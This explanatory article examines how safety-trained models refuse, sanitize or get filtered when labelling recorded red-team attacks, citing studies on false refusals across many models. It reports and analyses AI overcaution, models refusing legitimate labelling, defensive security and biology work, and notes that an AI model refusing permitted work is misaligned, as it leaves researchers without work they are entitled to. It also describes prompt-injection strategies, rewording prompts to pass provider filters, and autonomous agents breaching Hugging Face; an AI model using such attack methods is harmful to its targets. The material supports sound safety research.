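# Refusals and sanitized output when safety-trained models label harmful material

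## How language models turn recorded attacks into named groups

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before malicious users do. A red-team attack is a prompt or conversation written to make the system misbehave, for instance by leaking a customer's records or explaining how to commit a crime. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red teaming as probing a language model for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, and then updating the model to avoid them. The record of an attack includes the attacker's messages and the replies of the model under attack, called the target model.

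To find out what recorded attacks on a language model contain, developers and researchers now often use another model, the labelling model. It writes a summary of each attack, an algorithm clusters attacks with similar summaries, and the labelling model gives each cluster a short name. Most models capable of this work are safety-trained, meaning their developers have trained them further to decline or soften answers to requests judged harmful. Red-team data consists largely of such requests. Although the labelling model only has to describe them, it may refuse, or describe the attacks so mildly that a dangerous cluster gets a harmless-sounding name.

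### Why nobody reads the attacks one by one

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, plotted them on a two-dimensional map and named the visible clusters by hand. Later work on attack data automated more of this process. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that picks a few representative attacks from each cluster, starting with the most central one and adding others as different in meaning as possible, and has a language model write a title from them. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) revisits the 38,961 attacks, only a limited number of which crowdworkers had tagged. It describes the results of grouping them with BERTopic, a program that finds topics in text. BERTopic found 38 topics and left 11,365 attacks, nearly three in ten, unassigned.

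Collections of recorded attacks have since become too large for one person to read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts within a month. Reading them at one minute each would take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen working years. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later three-week competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding duplicates.

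Suppose one such collection holds 400 conversations in which attackers try to make the target model write fake text messages from a bank's fraud department, asking the recipient to reply with a one-time passcode. Scams are ordinary red-team material; the 2025 competition listed them among the outputs its target models were not supposed to produce. Some attackers ask outright. Others claim the message is for a novel or for a course that teaches bank staff to recognize fraud, and a few write in Portuguese. The conversations share a purpose but hardly any wording, so a keyword search would miss many that grouping by meaning can bring together.

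### Clio, stage by stage

The best-documented system for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues presented in *Clio* (December 2024). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built it to learn how people use its Claude.ai assistant without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 let three outside research institutions run studies with it. Other providers have comparable systems, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, found them too poorly documented to test; for example, their prompts were unpublished.

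Clio first asks a model a question about each conversation, such as what the user's overall request was. The model answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details. For one of the bank conversations, a good answer would be that the user asked for a text message posing as a bank's fraud department to obtain a passcode. The published version uses Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, for this stage. That choice makes sense because the stage runs once per conversation and accounts for nearly all of the cost. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the summaries.

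A second program, a sentence transformer, turns each summary into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. Clio then groups the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Someone fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In doing so it tries to make the sum

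Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

as small as it can, where xᵢ is the vector of summary i and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. BERTopic can set an odd text aside as an outlier, whereas k-means gives every summary a cluster, however little it resembles its neighbours. Clio's k can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret, since they would help abusers estimate how much coordinated activity could pass without forming a cluster of its own.

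A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published version, names each cluster. It receives 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 summaries from other clusters that are nearest to its centre. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The contrast matters in the bank example, where the nearest summaries from other clusters might describe scam texts in the name of a courier firm, and perhaps also genuine fraud alerts that a bank employee wanted help with. "Write text messages about bank accounts" would fit all 400 members of the cluster, but also the genuine alerts. "Write texts impersonating a bank to steal passcodes" fits the members and excludes both the courier scams and the genuine alerts.

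A thousand such names are still too many to browse, so Clio merges clusters into broader ones. It turns their names and descriptions into vectors and sorts them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters each. For each neighbourhood a model proposes broader categories, and it then removes near-duplicates across neighbourhoods and assigns every cluster to the category that suits it best. Finally it writes a fresh name for each category from the clusters that ended up inside it. The number of clusters is meant to shrink by a constant factor from one level to the next,

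nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)),

where nₗ is the target number of clusters at level l, n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and the top, and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the factor is one tenth, which puts about 100 in the middle.

Only the first stage of this process uses the conversations themselves. K-means then groups vectors of summaries, the naming model reads a hundred summaries, and the hierarchy is built from names and descriptions. Anthropic explains that no human analyst takes part in these steps.

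The analyst ends up with a map or a tree of titles. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of someone who zooms into a broad category called "Writing", sees a large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimization, or making pages rank high in search results), and flags it for review. In a similar real case, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them.

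Authorized staff can open a cluster and read examples from it, but they first have to choose it from thousands, mostly by its title. A title like "Draft customer messages for a bank" gives them no reason to open it. The interface can also colour clusters by size, growth or safety classifier scores, which gives an analyst a second chance to notice a badly named cluster if someone has computed those scores.

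### From user traffic to red-team data

Clio normally processes conversations that are mostly harmless. The largest category in a sample of one million Claude.ai conversations was web and mobile app development. A red-team collection is nearly all harmful, so a weakness that affects only harmful conversations will affect nearly all of it.

The stages do not depend on where the conversations come from. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations in which many users were testing the models' limits, and got a large cluster titled "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". So a safety-trained model can, at least sometimes, name such material bluntly.

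Dziemian and colleagues applied much the same design to attacks from their 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent reads while it works. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, tagged each submission with up to eight attack strategies and wrote more than 150,000 descriptions of them in total. An embedding model turned these descriptions into vectors, and k-means sorted them into nearly 1,000 clusters. Gemini 3 Flash then named and described each cluster from ten randomly chosen members, whereas Clio's naming model reads fifty. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, condensed the names into a short list. The researchers checked it by hand and settled on 27 strategies, including "Fake Chain of Thought", which plants invented reasoning for the agent to adopt as its own.

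The two systems prompt the first model with different questions, which largely determine which attacks are grouped together. A labelling model should give all 400 bank conversations much the same summary when asked what the attacker wanted. If it were asked how the attacker went about it, the conversations with the novelist's excuse would join a cluster of fictional framings, alongside attacks that have nothing to do with banks. Both groupings are useful, and both depend on a labelling model that will describe the conversations plainly.

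### Asking for harm and asking for a description of it

A safety-trained model may not label harmful material plainly. In a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, crowdworkers saw two possible replies at every turn of an attack and marked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which gives lower scores to replies that people are likely to find more harmful. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce replies with higher scores. Because a model can score well on harmlessness simply by refusing to help, they also trained the preference model to predict helpfulness. Another of their systems generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful. It was the hardest to attack at every model size, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

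Developers have since described the behaviour they want in much more detail. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Developers also keep helpful-only versions of their models, which are trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones, though normally only inside the company.

A model that labels recorded attacks has to distinguish a request for harm from a request to describe it. "Write a text that poses as a bank and asks for the customer's passcode" is a request for harm, because a model that complies produces a scam message ready to send. If the same sentence appears in a recorded conversation and the model is asked to state what the user wanted, the correct answer is a one-sentence description of the scam, which nobody can use to defraud a bank customer. A model that declines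 to write this description makes a false refusal, meaning that it turns down legitimate work because the text it has to process is harmful.

Providers' own rules reflect this difference, at least in part. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, summarizes one edition of OpenAI's rules as forbidding the model to generate certain restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, but allowing it to transform such content when the user supplies it. The rules prohibit even transformation for sexual content involving minors. Transforming other material can also be risky. A summary of an attack on a chemistry assistant could include quantities and reaction steps, and so reveal some of what the attacker wanted. Describing the bank messages carries no such risk, so a refusal to do so is easy to recognize as a mistake.

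### How the labelling fails

The most obvious failure is that the labelling model refuses the task. Instead of summarizing the bank conversation, it returns a sentence such as "I can't help with creating fraudulent messages", as if the researcher had asked it to write one. In a partial refusal, the model does the task but leaves some of it out, or adds warnings and moralizing. For example, its summary might mention a deceptive text message but omit the bank and the passcode, then end with a reminder that fraud is illegal.

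The provider may also block the request. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests and, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, also runs classifiers that detect and block harmful conversations. Such filters are separate from the model, so they can stop a request or a reply regardless of what the model would do. A researcher who sends the 400 bank conversations through such a service might get 380 summaries and 20 error messages.

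A model may also answer the request but sanitize its output, making it milder, vaguer or more neutral than the material it describes. For example, it might summarize an attack as a request for help with a customer message for a financial institution, which leads to a cluster named "Draft banking communications". Error messages and most outright refusals are easy to count, but a sanitized summary has the same form as a good one, so it passes to the next stage unnoticed. Clio had this problem even though its prompts instruct the model to describe harmful topics specifically. When Tamkin and colleagues manually checked the cluster titles for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, the most common fault was a title too generic about the type of harm.

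## Why a labelling model refuses to describe an attack

A labelling model receives the researcher's instruction and the recorded attack as one stretch of text. Most of that text is usually the attack, which resembles what safety training taught the model to refuse.

### A harmless task with harmful text inside

Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, give a formal account of this situation. They studied hate-speech detoxification, in which a model rewrites a hateful message in neutral language but keeps its meaning. Each input x consists of an instruction and a content segment, and the model M returns an output y = M(x). Four functions, each with the value 0 or 1, describe the input and the output:

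- t(x) = 1 if the content is toxic.
- g(x) = 1 if the task is inadmissible, for example because the instruction asks the model to endorse the hatred.
- r(y) = 1 if the output is a refusal.
- s(y) = 1 if the output contains superfluous warnings or moralizing.

A refusal is correct if g(x) = 1. The false refusals F and the partial refusals P are the sets

F = {x : g(x) = 0 and r(M(x)) = 1}

P = {x : r(M(x)) = 0 and s(M(x)) = 1}.

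Neither definition includes toxicity. Detoxification always starts from toxic text, so toxicity alone cannot justify a refusal, and the same holds for labelling. A request to summarize one of the bank conversations has harmful content but an admissible task, so a refusal belongs to F. If the model writes the summary and adds that fraud is illegal, the input belongs to P. The definitions miss a failure that matters for labelling. If the model leaves the bank and the passcode out of the summary without saying so, r = 0 and s = 0, so the summary counts as a success.

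Im and colleagues gave nine models only a one-sentence instruction to detoxify a text while preserving its meaning. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The texts were about 47,000 offensive or hateful messages from three English datasets. Another model judged the outputs and agreed with human annotators on 87% of a sample. The researchers counted partial refusals as refusals.

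Every model refused some messages, at rates from 2.7% to 32.5%. The rates depended heavily on the dataset. Mixtral had the lowest rate of all nine models on one dataset (3.7%) and the highest on another, HateXplain (32.5%). HateXplain names social groups far more often than the other two datasets, which Im and colleagues think explains its high refusal rates.

The refused messages were, on nearly all models, more toxic than the average message in their dataset. Swear words mattered less: only about half of the refused messages in one dataset contained any, and only about a fifth in HateXplain. The researchers also calculated a bias ratio for each target group,

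R_c = (share of group c among the false refusals) / (share of group c in the dataset).

The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideologies, but 0.81 for gender and sex. A ratio of 1.63 means that a group mentioned in 10% of the messages would account for 16.3% of the refusals.

Refusal rates also differed between languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of a set of Spanish messages, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of a Chinese set. These sets contain different messages, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of language. Im and colleagues came closer to isolating it by translating the HateXplain messages into Chinese, having GPT-4o mini detoxify them, and translating the results back into English. False refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%, even though the task was the same and the meaning should have been too, if the translation was faithful.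 The researchers suspect that safety training centred on English leaves models less sensitive to toxic Chinese, but the translation may also have softened some messages before GPT-4o mini read them.

### The same text under different tasks

Detoxification has to preserve the meaning of a hateful message, whereas a label only has to state what the message was. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested tasks that are closer to labelling. They put ordinary, sensitive and harmful text into twelve tasks and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. One task was to give a few keywords for a passage, which is close to what a labelling model does when it names an attack. The model falsely refused 24.0% of the legitimate prompts of this kind. These are the rates for all the tasks that Maskey and colleagues class as benign:

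| Task | Prompts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a sentence | 49 | 36.7% |
| Judge the sentiment | 47 | 27.7% |
| Give keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Draft a message | 186 | 6.5% |
| Tag parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the characters | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the words | 186 | 0.5% |
| Decrypt a cipher | 60 | 0% |
| Answer from a given context | 30 | 0% |

Whether harmful text triggers a refusal therefore depends on the task. The model rarely refused to shuffle words or tag parts of speech, neither of which requires saying what a text means. The three tasks with the highest refusal rates all deal with meaning, as labelling does. However, two of those rates are based on fewer than 50 prompts, and the deciphering and context tasks used their own texts, so the ranking is only approximate.

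The same study also ran into false refusals by a much newer model. Maskey and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each reply as an answer or a refusal, then checked its labels by giving 270 replies to Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the checks failed for safety reasons, even though Sonnet 5 had only the harmless task of stating whether another model had answered.

Other evidence suggests that many models process harmful text readily. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on every combination of 1,357 harmful passages and nine harmless tasks, including summarization. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 40.0% of all summarization replies as harmful, and 74.0% of those from Qwen3. A flagged summary shows that the model did the task and kept much of the harmful content. The unflagged replies include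 refusals but may also include summaries too mild to flag, so their share is only an upper limit on the refusal rate. On average, a passage with graphic violence led to a harmful reply in nearly five of the nine tasks and a hateful passage in fewer than one, which fits the refusals that Im and colleagues found for hate speech.

Chu and colleagues regard this compliance as a fault. They point to a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public, such as texts on weapon production, and argue that a model should likewise stop when a harmless task contains harmful content. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) raises a related concern for models that read images. The guidelines for ChatGPT and Gemini prohibit spreading harmful text, and describing such text from an image can count as spreading it. But the paper accepts that the task may be legitimate, for instance when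 lawyers have to work with harmful material.

In the notation above, this is a dispute about g. If admissibility depends on the content as well as the instruction, many refusals that a red-team researcher calls false are correct. The argument is convincing for a translated weapons manual, which is as useful to a criminal as the original, but much weaker for a summary saying that an attacker wanted a weapons manual. A model trained to refuse whenever it sees harmful content, regardless of what its output would reveal, could not label a red-team collection at all.

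### When a stated purpose does not help

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining that the work is legitimate, as a researcher would naturally do after a false refusal, can go along with more refusals. The study analysed 2,390 prompts from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned event in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. All three models date from 2024.

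The researchers searched the prompts for eleven words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of these words, 2.72 times the rate for the others (11.2%). The words may not account for the whole gap, since the two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. By type of work, the models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (making a system harder to break into) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis, but none about log analysis. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the automatic detector classed 50% of a sample of replies as refusals, while human readers classed 35% as refusals.

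A second analysis in the same study suggests that the models react to more than single words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or claims of authorization reached 0.572, while one given vectors representing the meaning of the whole prompt reached 0.827. Refused prompts also lay close together. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt. This agrees with the detoxification study's finding on swear words. Refusals seem to depend on how closely a text as a whole resembles harmful requests, and attack vocabulary adds to the resemblance.

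Some defenders mentioned in their prompts that they were on the defending team or taking part in an authorized exercise. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts and 11.6% of the others. They refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both attack words and a claim of authorization, compared with 28.7% of those with attack words alone. The 50.0% figure deserves little weight because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both features.

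To test the effect of authorization more directly, Campbell and colleagues rewrote prompts to remove the claims of authorization while keeping the technical request. Refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of this drop may simply come from trying again, because the researchers describe rewriting prompts that the models had already refused, and retrying those prompts cannot increase the number of refusals.

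Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may mark a request as sensitive, since people rarely justify harmless requests. Attackers also often claim to be security researchers, so a model may have learned in training to associate such claims with attempts to get round its safeguards. The second explanation is particularly relevant to red-team data. In the bank example, some attackers said they needed the scam message for a course for bank staff. A labelling prompt that opens with "This is for safety research" may look like another such excuse.

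These results do not apply directly to labelling. A defender may ask for something an attacker could use, as when one student asked for a program that tries default passwords on every machine in a network. Refusing to write that program is easier to justify than refusing to describe the request in one sentence. The defenders also wrote the sensitive words themselves, whereas a labelling prompt quotes someone else's. Still, the study shows that a legitimate purpose does not reliably prevent a refusal when a request resembles an attack, and a labelling prompt usually contains a complete attack. Campbell and colleagues also raise a problem with autonomous security agents that applies to automated labelling. A student can rephrase a refused question, but a program that sends thousands of prompts will do so only if someone has built in that step.

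### How safety training produces false refusals

In safety training, developers show a model harmful requests and the replies it should give. The reply often begins with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated which of these two parts causes false refusals. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the replies to the harmful requests.

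They then tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, like how to blow up a balloon. On XSTest-Safe, a standard set of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% after training on the stock sentence and the explanation together, and 71% after training on the explanation alone. The model hardly became less safe, as its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

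Kim and Kim explain this by treating a prompt x as a combination of two signals,

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x),

where φ_sem stands for what the user means and φ_surf for surface features such as alarming words. The equation is a way of thinking about the problem, and does not claim that a model stores the two signals separately. If the same opening follows every harmful request, training can link that opening to any surface feature the requests share. A harmless question with the same feature then triggers it too.

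Further experiments support this. In the Llama model trained with stock refusals, a risky word had the most influence on the start of the reply for 48 of 79 XSTest-Safe questions, compared with none in the model trained on explanations alone. Fixed wording reduced the share of XSTest-Safe questions answered even when it contained no refusal. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" lowered the share from 71% to 44%. With fifteen different refusal sentences instead of one, the model answered 55%.

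In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to replies about requests containing one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88% without any stock refusals, and its answers to questions with "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. The effect was less clear for "money". The model answered 60% of money questions without any stock refusals and 36% when the refusal accompanied that word, but it also answered only 42% when the refusal accompanied any of the other words. With 50 questions per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

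This explains false refusals of harmless questions better than it explains refusals to label attacks. The balloon question only sounds harmful, whereas a recorded attack is also harmful in meaning. A model could fully understand the bank conversation and still refuse to summarize it if it treats the attacker's request as the one it has to answer. Preventing that would probably take training examples in which harmful text is the material for a legitimate task. All 256 safety examples in Kim and Kim's data were harmful requests that the model should decline.

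Stronger safety training can make the problem worse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to reject more truly toxic prompts may also lead it to reject many that are only superficially similar. Research on how models work internally suggests why the two kinds of prompt are hard to separate. A model represents a text as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. Researchers can average these numbers over prompts the model refuses and over prompts it answers, then subtract the second average from the first to get a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers produces more refusals, and removing it produces fewer.

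Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated such directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including refusals of hate speech, crime, incomplete questions and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, which ranged from a legal warning to a short statement of confusion. When Joad and colleagues broke the models' internal numbers down into smaller features, they found a core shared by many kinds of refusal and other features specific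 to a style or subject.

Maskey and colleagues found a clearer separation for harmful text inside legitimate tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers group prompts mainly by task, and a falsely refused translation prompt lies close to the translation prompts that the model answers. Removing the general refusal direction lowered false refusals from 55% to 25%, but it lowered correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. A separate adjustment for each task eliminated false refusals and left correct refusals at 30%. The contrast between false and correct refusals was much weaker in the other two models they examined. If larger models work similarly, refusing to summarize a scam relies largely on the same internal features as refusing to write one, and the task partly affects whether those features activate.

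### What has changed in newer models

Developers have reduced some kinds of false refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic test sets for over-refusal are nearly saturated for current models, which leaves little room to measure further progress. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports substantially fewer default refusals from newer GPT and Claude models than from their predecessors, although a newer Qwen model refused more often. Chu and colleagues' results suggest a similar trend for harmless tasks that involve harmful text, with GPT-5.2 producing harmful output in 35.5% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

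In biology, however, some recent models refuse a large share of legitimate work. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on biological research prompts, including twelve benign ones, each run five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small, but some other developers' models refused far less. Across all the prompts, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Wording still strongly affected some models. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the prompts in their original form and 86.7% under one alternative framing.

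*BioFirewall* (2026) had models screen 200 biological sequences, a task that closely resembles labelling. Half the sequences were stand-ins for toxins and half were harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89 (71 toxin stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences), and Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than Haiku 4.5, refused 94 (57 toxin stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences). A researcher who used Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 to label attacks on a biology assistant might likewise end up without labels for the most dangerous attacks more often than for the rest.

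Even the newest models can refuse for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes offering models harmless choices between a certain reward and a gamble. In one version, requests to Claude Opus 5.5 ended in refusal 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain reward did. The older Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of these choices.

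Some refusals in such tests come from a provider's filter rather than the model. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded refusals on 64.0% of items for Claude Opus 5 and 41.4% for Opus 5.5, nearly all with a notice about restricted cyber content. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* counted the two sources separately for Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts from public refusal tests. The model refused 790, and Anthropic's input classifier blocked another 794 before they reached the model, including 517 that the test sets label as benign.

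## When the provider blocks the request

The classifier that blocked requests to Opus 5 in that last test is a provider filter, which runs separately from the model. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 with such classifiers and Claude Mythos 5 without them. OpenAI also distinguishes training a model to refuse malicious requests from monitoring its traffic with classifiers, and warns that these measures may affect security professionals.

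### What the caller receives

A program that sends recorded attacks to a labelling model is written to receive a summary of each one. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, current Claude models return a normal response rather than an error when a filter blocks the request. The response has status code 200 (success), empty text, and a "stop_reason" field set to "refusal". A second field usually names the policy area, such as cyber harm, biological harm or general harms. The filter can also cut off a reply partway through, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

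Calling a provider's block a "refusal" is confusing, because the model itself has not declined anything. A model that declines normally does so in ordinary text. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, records a final block by the filter as "content_filter" instead. Anyone counting refusals in a log therefore needs to know what "refusal" covers there.

Blocks are especially easy to miss in a batch, a large job that the provider processes in the background. Batches are a natural way to label thousands of attacks. Anthropic marks a blocked item as "succeeded" and warns that monitoring based on error rates never detects these blocks. A pipeline that checks only whether each item succeeded would store an empty summary and continue.

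According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models when a customer's suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. Requests then fail with the error code "cyber_policy". Customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from retaining their data can also get this error for a single suspicious request. An error is easier to notice than a successful response with no content, but a revocation stops the whole labelling job, including the attacks unrelated to hacking.

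### Why a collection of attacks triggers filters

A labelling request contains the attack in full, so a filter that looks for attack text will find it. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger its cyber classifier, and its billing rules hint at where mistakes are common. It charges for requests blocked before any output only in three categories, where it measures few false positives: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning. It does not charge for those blocked for cyber harm or general harms, which probably cover most red-team attacks, including the bank messages.

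The researcher's own instructions can also cause a block. Anthropic's filter against reasoning extraction can block a prompt that asks the model to fill in a scratchpad before it answers or to put its reasoning in a separate output field. Both are common ways of getting more careful answers. A labelling prompt that does either could fail even on a harmless conversation, and in this case Anthropic recommends changing the prompt rather than trying another model.

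Volume adds to the problem because ten thousand recorded attacks sent for labeling in one evening look much like one customer attempting ten thousand attacks. In June 2026, OpenAI said that an account sending many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology could face additional checks on all its requests to two GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. For GPT-5, OpenAI says that an organization that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days.

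OpenAI encourages developers to send an identifier for each end user, so that it can block one person instead of a whole organization. This works well for a company whose customers misbehave. It helps a red-team researcher less, because the labelling job still stops even if colleagues keep their access.

The standard advice for getting past a block does not suit labelling very well. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends asking for a defensive outcome and leaving out exploit details it doesn't require. A researcher can easily state a defensive purpose, but the details often distinguish one attack from another, and removing them before the labelling model reads the attack would make the model's summary vague.

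Filters can also interfere with work that involves no attacks. Graphwise sells a tool that uses a language model to build taxonomies, which are organized lists of concepts for sorting a company's documents. Its *LLM Content Safety and Filtering Issues* (2026) warns customers that the model may decline to generate concepts for topics such as narcotics, money laundering and religion. This could affect a bank that wants categories for detecting financial crime. Graphwise suggests repeating the request unchanged, asking an administrator to lower the provider's safety thresholds, or rewording the prompt. For example, a customer might replace "a list of illegal drugs" with a request for a scientific taxonomy of controlled substances for regulatory compliance.

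Graphwise gives no figures and does not distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. Its first suggestion also conflicts with Anthropic's guidance that resending a blocked request to the same model usually produces another block. Retrying may help with a model whose answers vary between attempts, but a filter is likely to block the same text again.

### When another model answers

Some providers pass a blocked request to a different model, called a fallback model. The researcher then gets a summary instead of an empty reply, but it doesn't come from the model they chose.

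Early in 2026, OpenAI automatically rerouted some requests made to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. The request logs showed which model responded, but at first only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice, so other users could have missed the change unless they read the logs.

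Anthropic makes the fallback optional. A developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three, and the response identifies the one that answered. The switch can happen mid-reply. If the text is being streamed as the model writes it, the fallback model continues where the first one stopped, so two models may have written a single summary. In a longer conversation, Anthropic may send later questions straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the usual marker between the two models' text, but the usage record still shows which model ran.

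This information helps only if the pipeline saves it with the text of each summary. Suppose a researcher sends the 400 bank conversations to Fable 5, and a filter diverts 80 of them to Claude Opus 4.8. The 80 would probably not be a random sample, because attackers who asked outright for a scam message would be more likely to trigger the filter than those who said they were writing a novel. If Opus 4.8 wrote milder summaries, the blunt attacks would look less serious than the disguised ones, and the researcher might mistake a difference between the models for a difference between the kinds of attack.

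Fallback is also unavailable in Anthropic's batches, so researchers have to collect the blocked items and resubmit them. Outside batches, the caller can still get the original block if the fallback model has reached its usage limit. Anthropic advises developers to plan for the number of blocks they expect. A red-team collection could trigger many blocks, and whether an attack got a label would then depend partly on whether the fallback model had reached its limit.

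The provider may not disclose a change at all. In June 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly restricted the use of its new model for AI research. After researchers and developers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API callers would get a reason. The restriction concerned language model development rather than harmful text, but for a short time customers could not reliably tell from a response whether the model's abilities had been limited.

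### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The best-known case of blocked analysis began with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion started with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets to run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. They gained access to a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

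The company's responders had a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, find traces that would help recognize the intruder, identify the credentials it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This task resembles labelling red-team attacks in that a model has to read, describe and sort records of hostile activity. The material was more dangerous, though, because it included working exploit code and references to real credentials.

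Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with frontier models through commercial APIs. The work required large amounts of real attack commands and payloads (the code an attacker delivers to a machine), and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Hugging Face estimated that the model helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the attack data and the credentials inside the company.

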